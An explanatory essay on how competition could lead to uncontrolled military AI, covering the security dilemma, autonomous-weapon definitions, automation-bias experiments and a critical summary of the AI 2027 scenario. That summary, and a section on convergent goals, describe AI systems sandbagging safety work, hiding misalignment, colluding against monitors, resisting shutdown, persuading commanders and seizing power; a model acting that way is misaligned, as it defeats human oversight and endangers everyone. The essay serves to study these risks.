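# Military and state-backed AI as the feared outcome of unrestrained competition

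## What is feared, and the terms needed to discuss it

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. It includes drones that find their own targets, software that recommends where to strike, and the language models behind civilian chatbots when armies use them for intelligence reports. Many writers on AI risk expect this to end badly if nothing changes. They fear that states and companies, each afraid of falling behind, will hand more and more of warfare to machines, until a malfunction or a machine with the wrong goals causes harm that no one can stop.

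The fear breaks down into four steps:

1. Competition: rivals build military AI because none of them trusts the others to hold back.
2. Delegation: because machines are faster and seem to give an advantage, armies let them make decisions that people used to make, by formal order or just by habit.
3. Embedding: the machines become part of systems that a state cannot switch off, or could switch off only at a price it won't pay.
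4. Failure: the machines malfunction, interact in ways nobody planned, or pursue goals of their own.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, tell nearly all of this as a short story. Officers start by asking AI systems for advice and find the advice better than their own. A new weapon then cuts the warning time before an attack, so leaders who fear a surprise strike give the machines some power to retaliate. They would rather every country automated less, but they don't trust the other side to do it. One day a system detects an attack that isn't happening and hits back. The enemy's machines answer, and the war is over before anyone has worked out how it began. (The AI 2027 scenario, a longer forecast in story form from 2025, has misaligned AI where this one has a false alarm.)

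In the story, the machines gain power because they perform well, so a good record in peacetime is part of the danger. Embedding makes a slow failure hard to reverse, but it hardly matters here because nobody has time to switch the machines off. A failure that fast needs only the other three steps.

### What "default" means

The default path is what writers expect to happen if nobody acts together to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the phrase from William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who write of "a default path where we keep scaling AI without collectively agreeing to slow down". MacAskill and Moorhouse are forecasting the speed of technological progress, not a war, but warnings about military AI can take the same conditional form. In The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control,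 Red Cross warns*, Cordula Droege of the International Committee of the Red Cross says of autonomous weapons that "if we leave this unregulated", it will be much harder to put the genie back in the bottle.

The fear is about what happens if competition is unrestrained. A long period of such competition would count against it if people kept the important decisions, or if they gave those decisions to machines and the machines behaved well. If the major powers instead signed a treaty next year and kept to it, the absence of disaster would not prove the fear mistaken, because competition would have been restrained.

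The whole path requires every step to happen, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 70% chance, provided the earlier ones have happened, gives the whole path about 24% (0.7⁴). A fast failure that skips embedding has three steps, so the figure is about 34%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a person can find every step plausible and still think the outcome unlikely.

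Coordinated restraint would take the world off the default path. It means limits on building or using AI that rivals accept together, by treaty, informal understanding or matched pledges. Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross cites the agreements on biological and chemical weapons, antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions as precedents. However, the latest conference on autonomous weapons closed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to start negotiating a binding agreement. Restraint is one of several ways a race can end. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also lists outside force, a war that destroys the racers' ability to continue, and racing on until the AI systems are in control.

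### The security dilemma

The usual explanation for why states would join an arms race that might destroy them is the security dilemma, an old idea in international relations that John Herz named in 1950. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each must protect itself. When one state arms out of fear, its neighbour cannot be sure of its intentions, sees the new weapons as a threat, and arms too. Both end up poorer and no safer, and they may go to war even though neither wanted to.

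The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when rivals can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and the attacker has the advantage. The first condition applies to AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't easily be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. An analyst looking at a satellite photograph of a data centre can learn little about what the computers inside are for.

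The second condition is in dispute. Some of the analysts Rendall and colleagues survey worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would make a first strike tempting. James Fearon, another political scientist, thinks countermeasures would defeat attempts to find them. Rendall and colleagues add that the fear could do harm even if it were groundless, because a state that expects a first strike is quick to fire in a crisis.

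Hendrycks and colleagues use hypothetical numbers to show why a leader might automate weapons. The leader believes that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them and causing human extinction, while abstaining carries a 99% chance of losing a war. If we ignore the chance of losing the war despite automating, then automating has less expected harm whenever the leader considers defeat more than about a tenth as bad as extinction.

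Leaders who see defeat as the end of their nation will readily consider it bad enough to justify the gamble. But this depends mostly on the 99% figure. If the figure were 20%, defeat would have to be at least half as bad as extinction for the gamble to make sense. The calculation also counts only the harm to the country facing defeat, though extinction would kill people in every country, including those that had no say. If both sides reason this way, both will automate and neither will gain the advantage it wanted.

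The security dilemma describes rivals who arm out of fear. Reassurance won't help if a rival intends to attack, and historians often give Nazi Germany as the example. Readers' views on almost everything else in this debate depend partly on how far they think the United States and China are arming out of fear.

### Three things that are easy to confuse

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that a pilot steers and fires by remote control doesn't qualify, as the Turkish outlet Anews explains, but a weapon can qualify without containing any AI. Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross committee's weapons unit, gives the antipersonnel mine as an old example in an interview in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. He gives the loitering munition, which searches for an enemy radar and dives onto it,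 as a newer one. The soldier who launches such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when.

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) contains a draft description of lethal autonomous weapons systems. Government experts wrote it in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The description covers any combination of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon is still covered if a person sets the target's parameters beforehand, as with a munition programmed to find and attack radars.

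In September 2026 the group's chair explained the final wording further, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The test is what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or main function. A human choice counts if the attackers have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation, but not if they only name a class of objects and leave the machine to find members of it. The chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the experts had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September.

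Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats the capacity to choose targets as what distinguishes an autonomous weapon from other weapons. Sari (2026), in the legal paper behind that post, compares the US Defense Department's 2023 directive with the Geneva wording. The two are similar, though governments still disagree about where the boundaries lie.

A decision-support system is software that recommends or predicts while a person keeps the formal decision, such as a program that ranks buildings as possible targets for an officer to approve. Tamlyn Hunt, in Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future*, repeats the allegation that Israel used AI targeting programs on thousands of targets in Gaza, often with little or no human supervision. If that is accurate, it shows that a person can keep the formal decision while exercising little judgment.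 Such software does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon as long as a person really chooses the target and orders the strike.

A general-purpose model is one trained for many uses, such as the language model behind a chatbot. An army does not acquire a weapon just by using such a model. In 2023 Microsoft pitched the US Defense Department on using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help train a battlefield management system, and in January 2024 OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use. The same language model could summarise reports and rank targets, and engineers could in principle build it into a drone, the only one of these three uses that a treaty on autonomous weapons would cover.

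A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each use of force, as when a drone crew has to fire the missile itself. With a human on the loop, the system can use force without that approval, and a person can only supervise and intervene. Gisel gives the example of a warship's missile defence, which the crew supervises because incoming missiles are too fast for it to approve each shot. He considers the risk fairly limited because the ship is on the high seas and missiles have recognisable signatures.

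Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken either arrangement. An officer who has watched a program get two hundred recommendations right will probably not study the next one for long, even though the officer still formally oversees the program.

### Where the machines go, and how they fail

Delegation means handing a decision that people used to make to an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues cite MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency system revealed by a leak in 2014. It was meant to detect and block cyberattacks on its own, and there was talk of letting it strike back without a human involved.

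Delegating decisions to AI is most serious in nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which states detect a nuclear attack and order nuclear use. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on early-warning duty, saw his system report incoming American missiles and correctly judged it a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues think a nuclear counterstrike would have been the likely result had he passed the warning on. That is hard to establish, but the case does show that a person in that role can catch a false alarm. Rendall and colleagues point to a precedent for automating the decision to launch, the Soviet "dead hand" system.

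Critical infrastructure covers the systems whose failure would endanger a society, such as power, water, communications, finance and large data centres. A Russian military unit hacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours.

Embedding means building AI so deeply into such systems, or into an army's way of fighting, that switching it off becomes very disruptive. An air force that has disbanded the staff who planned missions by hand can still turn off its planning software, but it will then have nobody to plan its missions. Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), urges states to act before autonomous weapons become "entrenched in military practice". She is worried about habit and doctrine, which governments can change, though slowly and at some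 expense. Claims that a system has become technically impossible to remove are stronger and need separate evidence.

Failure can be an ordinary malfunction, like the false alarm in the story, or it can come from the interaction of systems that each work as designed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs amplified one another's reactions to normal market movements, and a trillion dollars of share value vanished within minutes. Prices soon recovered, but there might be no recovery from the military equivalent, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "flash war."

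The stranger possibility is misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers or operators did not intend. Developers often train AI by rewarding it for results, and a capable system may find unintended ways to collect the reward. As evidence that current systems knowingly break rules to do this, Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

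Loss of control is the state in which people can no longer predict, correct or stop what AI systems do. It may last minutes, as in the flash crash, or be permanent. People fear permanent loss of control most from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, which does not yet exist. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. They reject the idea that someone could simply switch it off, because almost any goal would give it a reason to prevent that. Embedding is a different problem, in which people could switch the machine off but don't dare to.

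Most people picture this danger as Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator* (1984) that turns nuclear weapons on humanity. Experts and campaigners use the image because everyone understands it immediately. Hunt ends his Scientific American essay on nuclear weapons with the hope of "no Skynet. Ever." Many also resist the image because it makes the danger easy to dismiss as science fiction and suggests a conscious, hateful machine, when a faulty sensor or a badly chosen goal would be enough to cause a disaster.

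### Four positions

People hold roughly four views of the default path, and some hold more than one. Some accept the path as described and believe that unrestrained competition will end in military AI that nobody controls. Others think ordinary military software and human error are more likely to cause disaster than a machine that escapes its makers' control. A third group expects people to lose control gradually, without any single catastrophe, or places the serious danger further in the future. A fourth group thinks losing the race is worse than running it, and would rather win or deter rivals than hold back. This group includes the US congressional commission that called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build human-level AI.

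## The case that unrestrained competition ends in military AI nobody controls

### The argument as it stood in 2023

In 2023, when Hendrycks and colleagues told their story of the false alarm, they had little evidence of what AI could do in war. They cited a program that had beaten a human F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, and a drone that had probably hunted retreating fighters in Libya without human oversight. Their case rested mainly on incentives. They concluded that failing to stop AI races would be "the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe".

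Speed is central to the argument. Modern sensors give commanders more information than people can digest, so armies use AI to sort it. Decisions then come faster, the enemy has to keep up, and people on both sides have less time to think. Each round of automation creates a reason for the next, so an army can end up with machines running its battles even though no officer proposed it.

Autonomy also makes it politically easier for leaders to start wars. Voters turn against wars when their soldiers die. Remote-controlled drones already weaken this check on leaders, but an army can use only so many because each needs an operator and a radio link that an enemy can jam. Autonomous weapons don't have these limits. AI could also help attackers hide their role in a cyberattack, and the victim might then retaliate against the wrong country.

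A larger arsenal may deter a dangerous rival, but it doesn't stop the weapons themselves from malfunctioning. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, on why deterrence, the usual response to such a rival, isn't enough: "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".

They also borrow an argument from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who held that natural selection operates wherever things differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. AI systems meet these conditions, because developers build new models from successful old ones and imitate their rivals' best work. An AI that never breaks the law has fewer options than one that breaks it when it can avoid getting caught, so the less scrupulous systems should become more common over time.

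With military AI, though, people do the selecting, and an army has good reason to reject a weapon that disobeys. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that developers under competitive pressure have little real choice. The biological argument is then only as strong as the claim about competition it was meant to support. The argument is strongest for faults that testing misses, because people can't select against a fault they haven't seen.

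Some of the best historical evidence offered for this case comes from companies. Boeing rushed out the 737 Max to keep up with Airbus and didn't adequately test a new control system, and 346 people died in two crashes. Competition led to that failure, but regulators could ground the aircraft afterwards, whereas the fear with military AI is of a failure from which nobody can recover.

### Losing control as the new danger

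Rendall and colleagues restate the argument for a world in which superintelligence may be close. They think an American race to build it would carry three dangers: China might overtake the United States, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of the AI.

All three become more pressing if progress is fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse predict that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". This would happen through AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build the next version. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge the sceptics' reply that a brilliant design must still go through procurement and production. If those steps set the pace, governments will have years to adapt.

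They deal with being overtaken briefly. At most one country can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States.

They give war more attention. A race would automate warfare faster, which would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis and might lead some governments to let AI launch nuclear weapons. It could also cause a war through misjudgment. If one side had secretly crippled the other's forces with a cyberattack, both might enter a confrontation expecting to win. Or a country might attack preventively because it expects its rival to gain a permanent advantage. The authors doubt that a preventive attack is likely now, because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think either country might take that risk if the other's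 AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for a crisis to begin.

Both of those dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. The new danger, according to Rendall and colleagues, is that the technology the rivals are building could itself prevail over them. A nuclear warhead can go off by accident, but it can't pursue aims of its own. A state that won the race might end up ruling the rest of the world, but a superintelligence that escaped control might rule the winner too. Racing harder, the ordinary response to a rival, does nothing against this danger and probably makes it worse.

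Their main reason is that building powerful AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race leaves less time for safety research and draws money and people away from it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to share what they learn. If several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious decides for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

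States add to the pressure because a government paying for the most powerful AI will want it to serve that government's interests, so the strongest systems may be built to expand a country's influence. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who think officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind a rival. If several powers do this at once, the result is "global Russian roulette".

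The weak point in this argument is the likelihood of misaligned AI, which Rendall and colleagues don't claim to know. They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat at all. In a survey from the same year, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that some power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

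James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot conceive of. The authors answer that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, yet biological warfare became a real danger. This is a fair reply to anyone who is reassured by how strange the threat seems, though it doesn't make the danger probable. Their case rests on the size of the possible loss, which they think would make it foolish to ignore even an unlikely threat. That is a good argument for caution, but much weaker support for a forecast that racing will end in loss of control.

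### Why an AI might seek weapons for itself

In the 2023 story, soldiers hand control to machines that do not seek it. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argue in a 2019 book chapter, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, which Rendall and colleagues cite, that an AI seeking power would itself seek military means.

A goal is "convergent" if it helps with almost any other goal. For example, an AI built only to prove theorems can prove more of them if it has more computers, and can't prove any if it is switched off. An AI built for almost any purpose therefore has a reason to gather resources and protect itself. Military strength helps with both, since it can defend the AI's computers against rival AI systems and people who want to shut them down.

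Rendall and colleagues point out that realist scholars of international relations explain why states seek power in much the same way, so the security dilemma could also arise between people and machines. People would fear that the AI was gaining an advantage, the AI would anticipate an attempt to shut it down, and each might have reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. Lukas Gloor, whom they quote, imagines an AI without an army seeking one by sending copies of its code, with engineering instructions, to governments that have little to lose and hope to dominate the world.

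If this is right, armies would give machines more power both because they wanted to and because the machines encouraged it.

The argument applies only to an AI that has lasting goals and plans for its own survival. A system that does one short task at a time and then stops has no reason to acquire an army. Even for an AI that did seek power, weapons might attract attention, and money or influence might work better. But Rendall and colleagues also cite the chapter for a claim that doesn't depend on AI being misaligned. If systems that put power first displace those that don't, competition among them could be catastrophic even when each does what its owner wants.

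### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how such a race might go between two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain's models run from Agent-1 to Agent-5, and each helps to build the next. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, and in the race ending everyone dies.

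In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little serious damage, and both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. By August, AI is speeding up OpenBrain's research 25-fold and DeepCent's 10-fold, and China is two months behind. Chinese diplomats sound out the Americans about an arms-control treaty, without success, while the White House asks the Pentagon for plans to attack Chinese data centres.

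This competition is the first of the four steps, and it depends on how fast the AI is improving. When a company makes two years of progress in a month, a rival two months behind is far behind, and neither side believes it can safely stop. A two-month gap would hardly matter at the speed of ordinary weapons programmes, and either side would lose little ground by pausing.

By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing OpenBrain's research, with the older Agent-3 checking their work. When Agent-3 adds random noise to some of the Agent-4 copies, they get better at certain safety research tasks, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it is processing ideas about deception and takeover far more often than its work requires. These warning signs don't prove that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain. Meanwhile, Agent-4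 has been running the company's cybersecurity, because it is the best hacker available and OpenBrain is afraid of Chinese spies.

That appointment is delegation, motivated partly by fear of a rival. *AI 2027* also has to assume that Agent-4 is misaligned and leaves only ambiguous evidence of it. In the scenario, the misalignment comes from a training process that can't distinguish honest answers from answers that look honest. The evidence is ambiguous partly because the models think in long strings of numbers that people can't read. *AI 2027* concedes that if the models still reasoned in mostly faithful English, the misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

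OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the public is furious, and the government sets up a committee with OpenBrain to oversee the project. Critics of a pause tell the committee that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is still only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain then retrains the model a little, which removes the warning signs without fixing the problem.

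The Chinese threat is one reason for the vote. Another, according to the summary of *AI 2027*, is that the company and defence officials who make the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down. The vote was close, and the committee would have stopped if two members had voted the other way.

In November Agent-4 produces Agent-5, designed to serve Agent-4's own goals rather than OpenBrain's. The models assigned to watch Agent-5 are either too weak to understand it or working with it. China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. By the end of December powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders are consulting Agent-5, most of them for hours a day.

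In AI 2027, Agent-5 becomes embedded in government, at first only because officials get into the habit of relying on it. People could probably still switch it off at this point, so it avoids an open coup and makes itself useful instead. The scenario assumes that most senior officials come to trust one system within a few months. Yet it also describes the Pentagon in late 2026 as slow to adopt OpenBrain's models because of bureaucracy and procurement rules. Those rules would have to be relaxed or bypassed very quickly.

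**Weapons and robots.** In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons and prepare a nuclear first strike, and it promises them better weapons. The commanders put aside their discomfort about taking people out of the loop. The Chinese AI is making the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and ordinary regulations don't apply, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month.

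This story illustrates Turchin and Denkenberger's argument, with delegation and competition reinforcing each other. The AI gets its weapons by telling each side that its existing fears about the other are true. This assumes that neither army can reliably check the claim without asking an AI.

Scott Alexander, the blogger and co-author who rewrote the AI 2027 scenario in a livelier style, is sceptical about how quickly it has robots built. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he compares the build-up to Willow Run, the American plant that was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government first asked Ford to build it. The scenario has superintelligence manage a comparable industrial conversion in one year. He is less worried about its assumptions on AI persuasion, because he thinks the story would end in much the same way if the AI were no more persuasive than a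 very good human.

In 2029, the two countries agree to end the arms race. Their AI systems propose replacing themselves with a single successor, Consensus-1, that would serve everyone. International monitors watch the old systems being removed. But the old systems designed Consensus-1 to serve their own goals. By mid-2030, it has enough robots that it no longer needs people. It releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the few survivors.

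The last of the four steps is failure. By then the states have agreed to hold back and to allow inspections, but the agreement makes no difference because they can no longer control the systems that carry it out.

In *AI 2027*, biological weapons do most of the killing, so the military buildup matters mainly because it supplies the AI with factories and robots. An AI that got them from ordinary businesses could bring about the same ending. The scenario therefore illustrates the fear of misaligned superintelligence better than the fear of military AI in particular.

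The story may also be too peaceful in one respect. In its race ending, China offers a treaty, loses ground and never attacks. Astral Codex Ten compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons in the 1940s, when a country about to fall permanently behind had a strong reason to do something desperate. China might likewise consider bombing American data centres.

In the other ending, which starts from the same events, OpenBrain goes back to a less capable model, brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can read. According to the summary of *AI 2027*, the researchers catch misalignment as it emerges and then build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. The committee happens to use its power fairly well. The United States slows down without a treaty with China and still comes out ahead, so in this scenario one country's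 caution is enough. That fits badly with the view that only coordinated restraint can take the world off the default path, although it depends on the United States having enough of a lead to slow down and on the committee behaving well.

### How the authors made the scenario, and how it is doing

The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and took comments from more than 100 readers. They weren't aiming for a particular ending. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point.

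*AI 2027* calls the task of forecasting superhuman AI "impossible" and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war. Its forecast through the end of 2026 mostly extends existing trends. After that, AI starts to speed up its own development, and its authors think the rise past human ability could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they describe. When they published, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

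Kokotajlo's record is a reason to take the technical forecasts seriously, but it is weaker evidence that he can predict how a committee will vote. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he wrote a rougher scenario in which he anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published on the AI Futures Project's blog in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo report that progress on the things they could measure was running at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. If that rate held from the scenario's publication in April 2025, the committee would vote in early 2029 instead of October 2027. A steady rate is a crude assumption, though, since the scenario depends on progress speeding up.

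The grade may be a little harsh. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog, apparently one of the authors, explains that they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, which made the gains later that year look smaller than they were. The group has since moved its forecasts for the main milestones slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

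The headline grade measures how quickly AI is improving, but none of the four steps is about speed. AI could improve as fast as forecast while governments refused to put it in charge of anything important. It could also fall years behind the forecast and still end up controlling weapons it wasn't fit to control.

### What a story can show

A detailed story feels more believable than a bare claim, but it is always less likely. "A war starts by accident" covers every way that could happen, and "a war starts by accident in 2028 after a committee votes 6–4" covers only a few of them. The race ending has at least seven turns:

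- China steals Agent-2.
- Agent-4 becomes misaligned.
- Researchers find only ambiguous evidence of it.
- The committee votes to continue.
- The president refuses a treaty.
- The generals take people out of the loop.
- The American and Chinese AI systems cooperate.

If each had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, all seven together would have a chance of about 21% (0.8⁷).

Using that figure as evidence against the general fear would be unfair, because some of the details are there only to make the story concrete. The theft could fail, or the vote could be 9–1, and the ending would be the same. The misalignment does affect the ending, because without it OpenBrain would have built a powerful and obedient machine, and the danger would come from whoever gave it orders. Many other stories also lead to a similar disaster, and the chance of such a disaster is the chance that at least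 one of them comes true.

Each step may also make the others more likely. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call competition a "risk amplifier", meaning that it makes every other danger more probable and more severe. When a government fears its rival, it delegates to AI sooner, tests less, and is more reluctant to switch anything off. Suppose each of the four steps had a 50% chance on its own. The whole path would have about a 6% chance if the steps were independent, but about a 26% chance (0.5 × 0.8³) if each later step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

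One step can also make the next less likely. An early failure that frightens people without killing many of them could make governments slow down. In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo causes such a scare, and foreign leaders hold summits to demand a pause. Fear of China outweighs the scare in the scenario, and the decision to continue passes by two votes.

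## The case that ordinary military software and human error are the likelier danger

A war could start by accident without superintelligence or any AI with goals of its own. In the 2023 story told by Hendrycks and colleagues, the disaster begins with a false alarm, which a faulty sensor can produce. People who find this kind of accident more likely accept the first two of the four steps, competition and delegation, but they expect an ordinary failure in which the software makes a mistake and a person under pressure believes it.

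In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, even though human operators were in the loop (Messmer 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, count two accidents and three deaths. They blame a mixture of faults in the automated tracking and identification systems, human mistakes, and an established habit of relying on the automatic settings.

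### AI in the war room

Most of the debate about military AI concerns weapons and targeting during a war. In *Computer says, “war”?*, Erskine and Miller (2026) examine the decision whether to go to war, and consider only existing technology. They think AI can enter that decision in two ways.

One danger is automated self-defence, in which a state lets a machine respond to an attack without human approval. The machine might be a program that strikes back at a hacker or an underwater drone that meets a rival's drone. Erskine and Miller describe a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which underwater vehicles escalate towards war, partly because an autonomous system can't interpret a warning shot. A human crew would probably understand the shot as a chance to turn back, but a machine might simply record that it was under fire.

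Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will credit decision-support software, such as a program that predicts what an adversary will do, with judgment it doesn't have. They describe the danger as "simulated capacities that may entice those in power to cede responsibility". A language model predicts which symbol is likely to come next. It isn't built to seek the truth, but its output reads as though someone had thought the question over. Leaders may therefore defer to it, or feel that it shares responsibility for what they do.

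Researchers disagree about how much language models understand, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer, because a leader who can't tell a sound recommendation from a fluent one risks acting on bad advice either way. Erskine and Miller's forecast is less well supported. They call the direct use of AI in decisions about war "imminent and inevitable" but concede that their proposal is speculative. Their evidence is mostly indirect, such as intelligence agencies' existing use of AI and contractors' reported tests of systems that predict enemy attacks.

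They also doubt that a human in the loop is much protection. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each may build its own AI. In a crisis, a president could face several conflicting machine assessments, or a single one that combines them. The conflicting assessments might be safer, because the president would know that some of them were wrong.

### Is the launch button a distraction?

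Singer argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons takes attention and money away from more realistic threats. Simulations at King's College London recently revived that fear.

Singer expects no government to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Politicians trust their own judgment too much to surrender the most important decision of their lives, and dictators are even less likely to do so. Singer compares conventional war to finding a needle in a moving haystack, which is a good job for AI, and using nuclear weapons to burning the haystack down. Armies don't need AI's help with that, since planners usually choose nuclear targets in advance.

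Instead, he argues that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war. It shortens the time leaders have to think, makes them more likely to misjudge one another, and feeds an arms race that leaves everyone feeling less secure. As examples of misjudgment, he cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. He thinks both myths contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. A rival's AI is harder to measure than its bombers, so similar myths should be easier to believe. Fake images make misjudgment worse, and American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated pictures online.

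Singer shows that research on AI and nuclear launch is well funded, but he doesn't show that other research has suffered for it. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue that fear of catastrophe helped build support for nuclear arms control, and that similar pressure led to the 1972 ban on biological weapons. They, too, dismiss the idea of machines deciding to exterminate humanity, so the disagreement is mainly about whether alarm helps. It probably does if it leads to the right rules, but a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would not address a warning system that misleads the person who launches them.

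That is also the main gap in Singer's argument about politicians. Pride may stop a president from formally handing over the decision, but it does much less to prevent deference to the warning system, because a president who insists on deciding personally still has to rely on its reports.

### Why people believe the machine

In one of several experiments on automation bias, Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a few seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The participants then usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answers. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. The advice was right or wrong at random, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, but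 the pattern suggests that a little knowledge of AI makes people trust its advice more.

The researchers later ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. After adjusting for other differences, it estimates that the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested.

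This is encouraging for armies, though the cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes. The cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did, so military training may not explain the difference.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported much more worrying results. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot gave its opinion, and they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's advice was random, although it did warn them that it could be wrong.

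When the robot disagreed, people in the first experiment reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In a larger online experiment, they reversed it 67.3% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The online participants also rated the robot as more capable than themselves. They showed some concern about killing, since those who had first seen civilians were less willing to change their minds than those who had seen enemies. But the participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task bears no resemblance to real military targeting.

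A study of radiologists suggests that expertise reduces the risk of being misled by a machine but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

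These results differ so much partly because the tasks do. The West Point comparison used pictures that people could check against a guide. In the robot experiments, people had to rely on a fading memory. The radiologists had the image in front of them, but reading it took judgment, and the AI had just been right ten times in a row. An officer watching for missiles is in a similar position to the radiologists, or a worse one, because any attack would be thousands of kilometres away and the system may have worked without trouble for years.

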